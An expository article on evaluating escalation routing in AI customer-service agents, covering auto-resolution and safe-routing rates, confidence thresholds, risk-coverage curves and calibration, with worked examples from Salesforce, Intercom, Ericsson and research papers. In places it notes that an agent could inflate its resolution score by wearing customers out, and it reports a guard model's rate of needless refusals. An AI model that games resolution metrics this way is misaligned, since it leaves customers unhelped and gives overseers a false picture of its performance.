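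Denominators also vary. Zendesk divides by all conversations, including those with only small talk. Microsoft's breakdown of outcomes covers only "engaged" sessions, in which the user got past the opening. If 100 of 1,000 sessions never get that far and the agent resolves 630 of the rest, it has resolved 63% of all sessions but 70% of engaged ones. The difference can be much larger when the agent is given only easy requests. Taobao's agent finished 35% of its chats without escalation, but only 5.8% of all chats were eligible for it. Even if it had taken every eligible chat, it would have finished only about 2% of all chats.

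### Counting customers who gave up

Suppose 50 of the 700 automatic closures in the running example happened because the customer gave up. The agent then resolved only 650 requests, so the auto-resolution rate falls from 70% to 65%. An operator who also removed those 50 customers from the denominator would report 650 out of 950, or 68.4%.

For the safe-routing rate, it is better to count an abandoned request as a wrong automatic outcome whenever the problem remained unsolved. If an abandoned request is simply not a resolution, it can't be a wrong one, so the rate would stay at 96.5% however many customers gave up, and an agent could protect its score by wearing people out. If all 50 abandoned requests were unsolved and none was among the 35 errors already found, 85 requests ended badly. The safe-routing rate then falls to 91.5%, and the error rate among the 700 closures rises from 5% to 12.1%.

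Some of the 50 may have left because they found the answer themselves, so the true rate is between 91.5% and 96.5%. To narrow the range, the operator would have to contact some of the customers who left or check what happened to their orders. Either takes more work than reading a dashboard, which may be why vendors count a customer's silence as a resolution.

### What Salesforce's customers report

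The largest recent dataset, Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (August 2026), includes an auto-resolution rate but no selective risk, and a safe-routing rate requires both. It covers businesses that used Salesforce's Agentforce agents from February 2025 to April 2026. Salesforce reports that agents escalated 32% of customer-service conversations to humans and solved "7 out of 10" without human help.

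These two figures add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because of rounding. That leaves no share for customers who gave up, although any service of this size must have some. Salesforce most likely counts every conversation that did not escalate as solved, which would make its solved figure a containment figure. If so, the safe-routing rate could be anywhere from 32%, if every contained conversation went badly, to 100%. Neither extreme is plausible, but nothing in the index narrows the range.

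The sample is also biased in the agents' favor. It includes only businesses that had agents in production in every month of the period, so it leaves out any that tried an agent and switched it off because they disliked the results, as well as any that started after February 2025. The 32% therefore describes deployments that lasted 15 months, and a company installing its first agent will probably escalate more.

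Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition*, a companion page, argues that agents can scale without degrading the customer experience, because the rate of autonomous resolutions held steady while the agents' share of service sessions grew more than 170-fold. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the escalation rate could stay level while the service got worse if more customers gave up and fewer asked for a person. The early rates also describe a very small part of these companies' traffic, since a share can't exceed 100% and one that grew 170-fold must have started below 0.6%.

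### Why 98% accuracy can hide missed escalations

Intercom has published more about its routing layer than most vendors. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, describes how the company replaced the language model that decided when Fin should escalate with a smaller, faster one trained on 4 million examples. The new model reads the conversation and the business's escalation rules, then chooses between escalating immediately, offering the customer a human, and letting Fin answer. It also gives a reason and cites the rule that applies. It was right on 97.4% of escalation decisions in the evaluation set. In practice, it handles 90% of cases and was right on more than 98% of them. The other 10%, mostly very long or complex conversations, go to a larger language model.

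An accuracy of 98% means 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Each may be a needless escalation or a missed one, and accuracy treats the two alike. If only 20 of the 1,000 decisions called for a person, a router that never escalated anything would also be 98% accurate, with an escalation recall of zero. In general, the worst case is that every mistake is a missed escalation, which gives

lowest possible recall = 1 − (1 − accuracy) / share of decisions that call for a person

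| Decisions per 1,000 that call for a person | Lowest possible recall at 98% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 300 | 93% |

Yarullin doesn't report what share of Fin's routing decisions call for a person, so a reader can't tell which row applies. That share is probably lower than the share of conversations that end with a person, because the router decides each time the customer writes. If 100 conversations contain five customer messages each, and 32 of those conversations should end in one escalation, only 32 of the 500 decisions (6.4%) call for a person, and recall could be as low as 69%. Fin's actual recall is likely higher than that. Some of its mistakes will be needless escalations or cases where it confuses escalating with offering to escalate, and Yarullin reports that adjusting the thresholds reduced missed escalations.

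He also describes an A/B test in which the new router significantly increased Fin's resolution rate. Confirmed resolutions rose significantly too, which is decent evidence that at least part of the gain was real. The overall rate could also rise if the router missed more escalations, because more customers would stop replying and Intercom counts many of them as resolved.

Even perfect escalation accuracy would not give a safe-routing rate here. Yarullin mentions escalating when the customer asks for a person, is angry, or meets one of the business's rules. If Fin confidently gives a wrong refund deadline to a calm customer who hasn't asked for a person, and no rule covers the question, the decision to let Fin answer counts as correct even though the answer was wrong.

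### A bank's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* reports recall, which Yarullin's post does not. Its triage agent, built by the bank NatWest, sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The handoff precision and recall mentioned earlier, both above 90%, are for a separate component that detects when the automated chat should end, such as when there are signs that the customer is vulnerable. This component then directs the customer to a more suitable route, such as a specialist phone line.

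The bank's researchers measured this with a set of trigger phrases, and a real customer in distress may not use any of them. Precision also depends on the share of messages that call for a handoff, so a test result may not hold in live traffic. If half the test messages called for a handoff, and the component caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, its precision would be 90%. If only 20 in 1,000 live chats called for a handoff, the same component would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 98 others, for a precision of 16%. Its recall would still be 90%, because recall doesn't depend on how common such chats are.

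A reader can't calculate a safe-routing rate from these figures either. The agent passes cases to specialist teams instead of settling them, so it has no automatic resolutions to get wrong. It could send a case to the wrong team, but the paper reports its accuracy only in relative terms, as up to 30.6% better than the bank's old phone menu in simulated conversations.

### Ericsson's bug router

The fullest figures come from a system that predates LLM agents. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (Borg, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine-learning tool that the telecom company Ericsson has used since April 2019 to decide which part of its engineering organization should handle each bug report. If its confidence is high enough, the tool assigns the report immediately. Otherwise it adds its prediction as a note and leaves the decision to senior engineers. From 2020 on,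 it routed 20–35% of reports automatically, 30% on average, and about 75% of these assignments were correct.

The tool assigned 30% of reports itself and got 25% of those wrong, which is 7.5% of all reports. If each assignment counts as a request, its safe-routing rate is 92.5%. The tool also records a prediction for the reports it leaves to people, so we can estimate how often it would have been wrong alone. The paper gives its accuracy over all reports as about 50% in one place and 62.5% in another. The previous section's formulas give an escalation recall of 85% and a precision of 61% if accuracy is 50%, or 80% and 43% if it is 62.5%.

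The researchers, several of them Ericsson employees, counted an assignment as right if the unit that first received the report also resolved it. Some reports have to pass through one unit before another can fix them, so a few of the "wrong" assignments were sensible. A wrong assignment is also easier to reverse than a wrong refund, since the unit can pass the report on, although one manager estimated that each mistake wasted 5 to 10 hours. The engineers who assigned reports by hand were right only about 75% of the time, so handing them the other 70% of reports was far from safe in the ordinary sense.

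Borg and colleagues compare Ericsson with the Turkish bank Türkiye İş Bankası, which has assigned all incoming issues automatically since January 2018. The bank receives about 380 issues a day, and about 15% go to the wrong team. The table lists both companies with the other deployments.

| Deployment | Share handled without a person | Share of those that were wrong | Safe-routing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
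| Agentforce users (Salesforce) | About 68% | Not reported | Between 32% and 100% |
| Fin's router (Yarullin) | Not reported with the accuracy | Not reported | Unknown |
| NatWest triage (*Helping Customers in Distress*) | None, since it only routes | Does not apply | Not informative |
| Ericsson (Borg and colleagues) | 30% | 25% | 92.5% |
| Türkiye İş Bankası (Borg and colleagues) | 100% | 15% | 85% |

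Ericsson's tool was wrong more often when it acted, but Ericsson has the higher safe-routing rate because the tool acted on fewer than a third of reports. The bank accepted twice as many wrong assignments per 100 issues as Ericsson, but its staff no longer had to assign any issues by hand. The bank's researchers found no objections to its tool, while some of Ericsson's engineers sent angry emails about theirs.

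## How does the escalation threshold trade safe routing against auto-resolution?

The simplest way to turn a confidence score into a routing decision is to compare it with a fixed number, the escalation threshold. The agent gives each result a confidence score between 0 and 1. Results that score at or above the threshold stand, and a person takes the other cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this rule for image classifiers, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use it for LLM agents. An operator can change the threshold without retraining.

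Raising the threshold can only move requests from the agent to humans, so the auto-resolution rate falls or stays the same. The agent can't make mistakes on requests it no longer handles, so the safe-routing rate rises or stays the same. The amount of auto-resolution lost for a given gain in safe routing differs from system to system.

### Three settings

In the running example, the agent resolves 700 of 1,000 requests alone at one threshold and gets 35 of them wrong. Suppose the operator also tries a stricter and a looser threshold on the same 1,000 requests. The agent would still get 200 wrong if it handled them all.

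| | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved alone | 500 | 700 | 850 |
| Wrong among those | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Auto-resolution rate | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 5.0% | 11.8% |
| Safe-routing rate | 99.0% | 96.5% | 90.0% |
| Escalation recall | 95.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Escalation precision | 38.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting spares employees 200 requests and lets through 25 more mistakes, or one for every eight requests spared. Moving from middle to loose spares them another 150 requests but lets through 65 more mistakes, about one for every two. More mistakes get through per request spared as the threshold falls, because each step lets through results that the agent was less sure of. Escalation precision improves with each step, so an operator who watched only that figure would choose the loose setting.

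### The risk-coverage curve

Three settings are only a sample of the possible ones. For any threshold τ, the two quantities to plot are:

coverage(τ) = results with confidence of at least τ / all requests

selective risk(τ) = wrong results with confidence of at least τ / results with confidence of at least τ

Researchers call the auto-resolution rate coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In the example, selective risk is 2% at 50% coverage, 5% at 70%, 11.8% at 85%, and 20% when the agent handles everything. A layer that escalated at random would produce a flat line at 20%. A perfect layer would keep selective risk at zero until 80% coverage, after which it would rise because only wrong results are left after the 800 right ones.

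*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots a real curve for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes. The network was wrong on about 29% of the images when it answered them all and on about 6% when it answered the half it was most confident about. The paper summarizes the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all thresholds. If we join the points from the earlier example with straight lines and assume that the risk falls to zero at the left end, the AURC is about 4.8%. Random escalation would score 20% and a perfect ranking 2.1%. Because even a perfect ranking has some area under its curve, the paper subtracts that area and reports the excess, which is 2.7 points in the example.

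AURC gives a lot of weight to confident mistakes. If the agent's most confident result is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and is still 10% after ten requests, even if the next nine results are correct. Among 1,000 requests, that one mistake adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as a mistake in the middle of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another but a worse AURC, because of a handful of confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

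Their alternative is to average what they call generalized risk, the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong, which equals one minus the safe-routing rate. In the example, generalized risk averages about 4.0%, so the safe-routing rate averaged over all levels of coverage is about 96%. Under this measure, a mistake at the top of the ranking counts only twice as much as one in the middle. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching measures changed the top three on five of the six datasets.

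An operator can't use either average to decide where to set the threshold. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret AURC as the expected risk if the target coverage were picked at random, which no operator does. AURC is useful for comparing confidence scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. A service that plans to automate half its requests should compare the scores at 50% coverage.

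### The cheapest threshold

To choose a point on the curve, the operator needs to know what escalations and mistakes cost. Suppose that confidence is calibrated, meaning that results with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, and that the employee always resolves an escalated case correctly. Both assumptions are generous. For a result with confidence p, the agent's chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so the expected costs are:

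- escalate: escalation cost
- resolve alone: (1 − p) × error cost

Escalating is cheaper when the escalation cost is below (1 − p) × error cost. Solving for p gives the threshold:

τ* = 1 − escalation cost / error cost

If an escalation costs $5 and a wrong resolution costs $50, the confidence threshold is 0.90. At a confidence of 0.95, the expected loss from resolving the case automatically is $2.50, which is less than the cost of escalating. At 0.80 the expected loss is $10, so the case should go to a person. This is Chow's threshold from the 1950s with the cost of a correct result set to zero.

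| | Escalations | Mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 × $5 = $2,500 | 10 × $50 = $500 | $3,000 |
| Middle | 300 × $5 = $1,500 | 35 × $50 = $1,750 | $3,250 |
| Loose | 150 × $5 = $750 | 100 × $50 = $5,000 | $5,750 |

The strict setting is best, even though escalating is worthwhile only when the agent is wrong more than 10% of the time and its selective risk at the middle setting is just 5%. That 5% is an average over all 700 requests the agent resolves at the middle setting, most of them easy. The agent resolves 200 more requests at the middle setting than at the strict one, and it gets 25 of those 200 wrong, or 12.5%. Resolving them without a human saves $1,000 in employees' time but causes $1,250 worth of mistakes.

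The best threshold may be slightly looser than the strict setting. The error rate across the 200 requests is 12.5%, but it could be below 10% for the most confident of them, in which case the agent should keep those. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju make the same comparison in their proof for a small increase in the threshold, which adds one escalation cost for each request it affects and removes an expected loss of (1 − τ) × error cost. The two are equal at τ*. The loss from a badly placed threshold depends on how many requests have a confidence close to it.

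Few companies know exactly what a mistake costs them, but a rough estimate may be enough to choose a setting. If each escalation costs $5, the loose setting is the cheapest of the three when an error costs less than about $12, the middle setting is cheapest between about $12 and $40, and the strict setting is cheapest above $40. Above $250, escalating everything would be cheaper still. A manager who knows only that a wrong cancellation costs between $60 and $200 can therefore choose the strict setting.

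The formula also treats the cost of an escalation as fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation. If a team can handle 300 cases a day, the 301st costs more than $5, because it waits until tomorrow or somebody works late. The operator could instead fix the auto-resolution rate at 70% and minimize selective risk, or cap selective risk and automate as much as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as the cost-based one. The system accepts a result if its expected error is below a cutoff, rejects it if above, and may have to choose at random if the two are equal. Random choice matters when scores are coarse, because if the agent gives 300 requests a confidence of exactly 0.9, a plain threshold has to accept all of them or none.

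However, a 5% cap on selective risk applies to the average across accepted requests, so very safe requests leave room for riskier ones. An operator with this cap should therefore not set the threshold at 0.95. In the example, the middle setting meets the cap exactly, even though the requests it accepts include 200 with an average confidence of only about 0.875.

If the scores are calibrated, the operator can estimate the number of mistakes at any threshold without checking answers, by adding up 1 − p over the accepted results, where p is each result's score. Errors in the calibration lead directly to errors in this estimate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows a related result, that the error rate of an optimal system can be calculated directly from its rejection rates.

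### A real system at three thresholds

*When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports enough figures to repeat this analysis. The system it describes reads public descriptions of software vulnerabilities in cars and matches them to techniques in a catalog of attacks. It confirms confident matches automatically, sends uncertain ones to an analyst and puts the least likely on hold. The researchers tested three thresholds on 185 proposed matches, 112 of them wrong.

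| Threshold | Confirmed automatically | Wrong among those | Safe-routing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 125 (67.6%) | 58 | 68.6% |
| 0.38 | 83 (44.9%) | 23 | 87.6% |
| 0.74 | 49 (26.5%) | 6 | 96.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.74 to 0.38 adds 34 automatic matches, and half of them are wrong. This is easy to miss in the overall accuracy, because 72% of all automatic matches at 0.38 are still right. The next step down adds 42 matches, of which 35 are wrong.

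Heo and colleagues intend the strictest setting for companies that record confirmed matches with no further review. They chose it from the high-precision end of the curve on separate data, without using costs. By the formula above, its threshold of 0.74 minimizes cost only if a wrong match costs about four times as much as an analyst's review. They warn that wrong matches can distort which vehicle threats a manufacturer addresses first, so the true ratio could easily be higher. At a ratio of ten to one, the threshold would be 0.90. The test also covered only 58 vulnerabilities, and the 95% interval for the share of correct matches at the strictest setting runs from 78% to 96%.

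The system also never proposed 25 of the 98 correct matches the experts had identified. No threshold could have caught these omissions, because a threshold applies only to the results an agent produces.

### When both rates can improve

Changing the threshold moves a service along its curve. To automate more while making fewer mistakes, the operator has to change the curve, using an agent that is right more often or a confidence score that better ranks right results above wrong ones. If a better score let only 15 mistakes through among 700 automatic resolutions, the running example would cost $2,250, less than any of the three settings above. A perfect ranking would reduce the cost to $1,000, for 200 escalations and no mistakes, and only a more capable agent could reduce it further.

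Changing only the confidence score can greatly affect the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores for the same ImageNet classifier. One was the probability that the network assigned to its top answer, and the other measured how much that probability varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network. When the classifier answered 60% of the images, its answers were wrong 10% of the time with the first score and more than 20% of the time with the second. In Heo and colleagues' system, a separate LLM call checks each match against evidence in the vulnerability's description. A right match outranked a wrong one 87% of the time with this check and 71% of the time without it.

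Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyze the distance between a real curve and the one a perfect ranking would give. In the running example, this gap is 5 percentage points at the middle setting, where a perfect ranking would make no mistakes. They trace it to several sources:

- cases whose answer nobody could predict from the input
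- a model too weak to learn the right answers
- a score that ranks results badly
- random variation in a small test sample
- imperfect training, or data that has changed since training

The customer with two orders who writes "please cancel my order" belongs to the first group. Using a stronger model wouldn't reveal which order they mean, but asking a clarifying question would.

In tests on photographs, larger networks came closer to the ideal curve, and averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most. Rescaling confidence, a common correction, made the stated probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged because it barely altered the order of the results. The operator may need a new threshold after rescaling, but has nearly the same choices as before.

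Published results can make it hard to tell whether a router has a better trade-off curve or just a different threshold. *R2V Agent*, in which a small model can call on a larger one, has an example of each. On a set of programming tasks, a router based only on the small model's uncertainty escalated 0.8% of steps and reached a 92.9% success rate. The paper's own router, which also used a program that scores each proposed action, did slightly better on both counts, escalating 0.6% and reaching 94.3%. On command-line tasks, a hand-built router escalated 66.0% of steps and reached 95.0%, while the paper's router escalated 33.9% and reached 93.3%. Neither router did better on both counts there, so the choice depends on how the harm from a failure compares with the expense of calling the larger model.

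The curve can also get worse while the threshold stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer-detection model on images from a hospital system that wasn't in its training data, and the model's gap widened. An agent could have the same problem when a shop starts selling a new type of product, because it may be just as confident about unfamiliar requests but wrong more often.

### Different thresholds for different requests

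Mistakes vary widely in cost, so the best threshold differs between requests. A single threshold would be best for all of them if every mistake cost the same and a given confidence always meant the same chance of being correct. Suppose a wrong delivery estimate costs the shop $10, wrongly canceling a $900 order costs it $500, and each escalation costs $5. The threshold should then be 0.50 for the delivery estimate and 0.99 for the cancellation. A shop that used 0.90 for both would escalate a delivery question at confidence 0.80, spending $5 to avoid an expected loss of $2. It would also let the agent cancel the $900 order at confidence 0.95, accepting an expected loss of $25 to save $5.

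Separate thresholds can also correct for scores that are less reliable on some requests than on others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) argues that when an image classifier's probabilities contain errors, a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off than Chow's single threshold. Similarly, if an agent's score of 0.90 means 95% accuracy on delivery questions but 80% on cancellations, the two types of request need different thresholds.

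The drawback is that an operator needs separate evidence for each threshold. An operator needs several hundred results with a confidence of 0.99 to check that only 1% of them are wrong, and a shop may not cancel that many expensive orders in a year.

For some requests, it makes sense to escalate every time, whatever the agent's confidence. Suppose 100 of the 700 automatic resolutions at the middle setting are refunds above a certain amount, and the agent gets 3 of them wrong. Sending all such refunds to a person lowers the auto-resolution rate from 70% to 60% and raises the safe-routing rate only from 96.5% to 96.8%. It also adds $500 in escalation costs, so on cost alone the rule pays off only if each of those 3 mistakes costs more than about $167.

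The case for a fixed rule is much stronger when the agent has no authority to issue those refunds. All 100 then counted as wrong before the rule, whatever the agent decided, so the actual safe-routing rate was 86.8% and the rule raises it by ten percentage points. A fixed rule also still works when the agent is confidently wrong, whereas an escalation threshold does not.

### Act, ask or refuse

A single threshold separates the requests an agent carries out from those it escalates, but an agent that takes actions sometimes gets a request it should refuse outright. Safety Sentry, a guard model built by Chen and colleagues, decides whether to execute, ask or refuse. It combines an adjustable threshold with a refusal rule that the operator can't loosen. It usually asks the user who set the task, so an escalation often takes just a quick confirmation.

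For each action an agent proposes, the guard reads the task, the steps so far and any notes on the user's preferences. It then assigns a probability to each of the three decisions. If "refuse" is the most probable, the guard refuses. Otherwise it sets the refusal probability aside and compares the other two:

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

The guard executes the action if q is at least τ and asks otherwise. With probabilities of 0.45 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.25 for refuse, q is 0.60, so the guard executes the action at a threshold of 0.50 and asks at 0.68. Moving the threshold never changes which actions the guard refuses.

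A weakness of this design is that the probability of "refuse" has no effect unless it is the highest of the three. With 0.45 for execute, 0.15 for ask and 0.40 for refuse, q is 0.75. This exceeds a threshold of 0.68, so the guard executes the action despite a 40% chance that it should have refused. A rule based on expected loss would ask a person here.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 7,767 agent steps. About half came from public benchmarks, and the rest from an agent working in real business software filled with invented data. Two LLMs labeled each step using a list of 14 patterns, and the authors settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Five of the patterns call for asking:

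- a critical detail is missing
- the requester's authority is unclear
- the action is irreversible and has a large effect
- the target is ambiguous
- nobody has verified the current state of the thing to be changed

The customer with two orders is an example of an ambiguous target. The third pattern works like a fixed rule because it calls for confirmation even when the user has nominally authorized the action.

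At a threshold of 0.68, the guard made the right decision on 91.0% of 1,436 test steps. It asked needlessly on 5.1% of the steps it should have executed, executed 5.0% of the steps where it should have asked, and refused 92.7% of the steps it should have refused. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate general-purpose model compared, was right on 72.7% of steps and executed 14.8% of those where it should have asked. DeepSeek-V3 asked needlessly on only 3.7% of the steps it should have executed, but it executed 57.8% of those where it should have asked. The comparison favors the guard because it was trained on thousands of examples labeled under the same scheme and the other models were not. Newer models have also replaced several of those models.

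These results give the guard an approximate safe-routing rate of 93% to 95%, if a wrong refusal counts as a wrong automatic outcome. Its auto-resolution rate, the share of steps it settled without asking, was roughly two thirds. At least 47% of its wrong automatic outcomes were needless refusals, which inconvenience the user but don't damage the system. Neither the safe-routing rate nor the auto-resolution rate would carry over to a real deployment, because the test set's mix of steps is artificial.

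Chen and colleagues also looked for the best threshold on individual services and found 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. They chose each threshold to minimize the sum of the rates of needless and missed questions, weighting the two errors equally on every service. The differences therefore reflect how the guard's scores are distributed on each service, not how much harm a mistake would do, although the paper describes them as riskier services having more cautious thresholds. Leaking a password is far worse than mislabeling a ticket, so a threshold that accounted for harm would probably be higher than 0.78 for the password manager.

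They had also picked 0.68 using the test data, which can make a result look better than it is. When they chose the threshold on other data, they got 0.65 and nearly the same accuracy. Moving to an unfamiliar service made a bigger difference. On an email system absent from the training data, the guard's accuracy at 0.68 fell to 85.4%, and it asked needlessly on 16.5% of executable steps, up from 5.1%. An operator who adds a new service should expect to choose the threshold again, using labeled cases from that service.

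## What does calibration of the routing layer change?

The formula for the cheapest threshold assumes that confidence scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that results with a confidence of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is a score's ability to rank right results above wrong ones.

Suppose an agent gives every request a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 80% of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but the routing layer can't use its confidence to decide which requests to hand to a human. Suppose another agent is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.99 and 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.98. Its confidence separates good results from bad ones fairly well, though both numbers are far too high.

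### Same ranking, different split

Suppose an operator squares every confidence score, so that 0.95 becomes about 0.90 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. Higher scores stay higher, so the requests keep their order, and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change because it depends only on that order. A threshold of 0.81 on the new scores gives the same split that 0.90 gave on the old ones. But if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.90, every request that used to score between 0.90 and about 0.95 now goes to a person.

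How much calibration matters therefore depends on how the operator sets the threshold. Heo and colleagues chose theirs from results on labeled cases. This method would select the same requests after any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores. An operator who calculates the threshold from costs, or predicts the number of mistakes by adding up 1 − p, relies on the actual values of p.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both calibration and ranking in a system where several copies of a model discuss a problem and the most confident one speaks next. The researchers collected 23,391 answers to olympiad math problems from the open model gpt-oss-120b. Its average stated confidence was 79%, but only 52% of the answers were right. Recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27.8 percentage points to 0.8 on answers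 held back for testing. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one barely changed, from 72.1% to 72.0%.

A fixed threshold of 0.70 accepted 75% of the answers when applied to the raw scores, and 59% of those were right. Applied to the recalibrated scores, it accepted 14%, and 91% of those were right. If each answer were a customer's request, recalibration would lower the auto-resolution rate from 75% to 14% and raise the safe-routing rate from about 69% to about 99%. An operator could have reached nearly the same split by keeping the raw scores and raising the threshold.

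### A constant bias

In the running example, suppose the strict setting is a threshold of 0.90 on a calibrated score and the middle setting is 0.80. An escalation costs $5 and a mistake costs $50, so 0.90 is the cheapest threshold. If the scores drift ten points too high, a result with a true 80% chance of being right gets a score of 0.90 and passes. The threshold is still set to 0.90, but it has the same effect as a threshold of 0.80 on calibrated scores. The agent then resolves 700 requests instead of 500 and makes 35 mistakes instead of 10.

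If the scores are ten points too low, a threshold of 0.90 has the same effect as a threshold of 1.00. Only a result certain to be right could pass, so the agent escalates almost everything. The table adds invented figures for a five-point bias.

| Scores are | Effective threshold | Auto-resolution rate | Safe-routing rate | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points too high | 0.80 | 70% | 96.5% | $3,250 |
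| 5 points too high | 0.85 | 63% | 97.6% | $3,050 |
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 50% | 99.0% | $3,000 |
| 5 points too low | 0.95 | 40% | 99.6% | $3,200 |
| 10 points too low | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | $5,000 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the general result. If τ* is the threshold that minimizes expected cost, an agent with a constant bias μ in effect applies the threshold τ* − μ, and its expected cost rises with the size of μ. This is because each step further below τ* lets through mistakes that cost more than the escalations it saves, while each step further above adds escalations that cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

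This compares only biases in the same direction. In the table, scores ten points too high add $250 and scores ten points too low add $2,000. The second figure is larger because half of all requests have a true chance above 0.90, and underconfidence sends them all to employees. With a different mix of requests, overconfidence could easily be the more expensive error.

Underconfidence is also much easier to notice than overconfidence, because employees complain when their queue doubles. Overconfidence raises the auto-resolution rate, which looks like an improvement on a dashboard, and nobody checks the results that contain the extra mistakes.

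### Measuring a confidence score

Three measures appear in most of the research. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts results into bins by confidence, such as 0.80 to 0.90, and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of results in the bin × |average confidence − share right|)

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one:

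Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the ranking score from Pishehvar and colleagues' math test. Here it is the chance that a random right result has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better, as is a higher AUROC.

Here are three possible scores for the running example, in which the agent would get 800 of 1,000 requests right:

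| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for every request | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for the 700 resolved alone, 0.45 for the 300 escalated | 0 | 0.108 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 for the same 700, 0.75 for the same 300 | 0.118 | 0.136 | 0.83 |

AUROC measures whether the score can separate right results from wrong ones. It is the same in the last two rows because the ranking is the same. ECE shows whether a threshold calculated from costs will work as predicted. At a threshold of 0.70, using the score in the middle row escalates 300 requests, while using the inflated score escalates none. The Brier score reflects both properties, so it is the best of the three for choosing between two scores.

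A buyer who compared ECE alone could choose badly. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to predict whether a model's answer is right, using 1,953 answers to benchmark questions. The models' own stated confidence, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.009, while a separate classifier trained for the purpose had an ECE of 0.107. But the classifier had a better AUROC (0.863 against 0.644) and a better Brier score (0.164 against 0.231). It is much more useful for routing, and an operator can recalibrate it too.

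Jiang and colleagues report a more extreme case with another open model, Gemma 4 31B, on math problems. A right answer outranked a wrong one only 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Recalibration cut the ECE from 0.443 to 0.001. Their method can't reverse a ranking, so it presumably gave almost every answer the same score, close to the model's 49% accuracy. The recalibrated score is therefore nearly perfectly calibrated but almost useless for routing.

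ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. The recalibrated gpt-oss scores had an ECE of 0.008 with bins of equal width and 0.028 to 0.047 with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Because ECE averages over the whole range of confidence, it can be low even if the scores are badly off near the threshold, where calibration matters most.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, connects these measures to money. He studies a small model that can hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. At the threshold where handing over and carrying on cost the same, he proves that

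excess cost per request ≤ error cost × average gap between estimated and true probability

With a $50 error cost and an average gap of ten points, the limit on excess cost is $5 per request. The actual excess in the table of biases was only $0.25 or $2.00, because many requests are too far from the threshold for a ten-point error to change the decision. ECE can never exceed the average gap, so a large ECE proves that the gap is large, but the gap can also be large when ECE is small. Shaikh recommends minimizing the Brier score, because the square root of its excess over the best achievable value is an upper bound on the gap.

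Shaikh also argues that no choice of threshold can compensate for poor calibration. This is too strong for a constant bias, which an operator can cancel by moving the threshold by the same amount, but it holds for wrong results that look just like right ones. In a simulation, he assigned the signals of successful cases to up to 30% of failing ones. The escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though accuracy also fell, from 95.2% to 85.7%.

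### Errors that cancel out

Suppose 400 requests get a confidence of 0.90, half of them delivery questions and half cancellations. The agent is right on 98% of the delivery questions and 82% of the cancellations. Over all 400 it is right 90% of the time, so the ECE is zero. If a mistake costs $50 and an escalation costs $5, the expected cost of resolving a request automatically is $1 for a delivery question and $9 for a cancellation. Resolving all 400 automatically costs $2,000, and so does escalating all of them. Escalating only the cancellations costs $1,200, but no single threshold can do that, because every request has the same score.

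Recalibrating all 400 cases together would change nothing, since the pooled score is already right on average. Recalibrating each type separately would give the delivery questions a score of 0.98 and the cancellations 0.82. This would also improve the ranking, which a single strictly increasing adjustment can't do. Each type would need its own labeled cases, as it would for a separate threshold.

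Real models make such offsetting errors. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's tests, GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was within two points of its actual accuracy, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Calibration also varies with difficulty. Across ten difficulty levels of math problems, Jiang and colleagues found an ECE of 0.10 on the easiest level and 0.31 to 0.41 on the five hardest.

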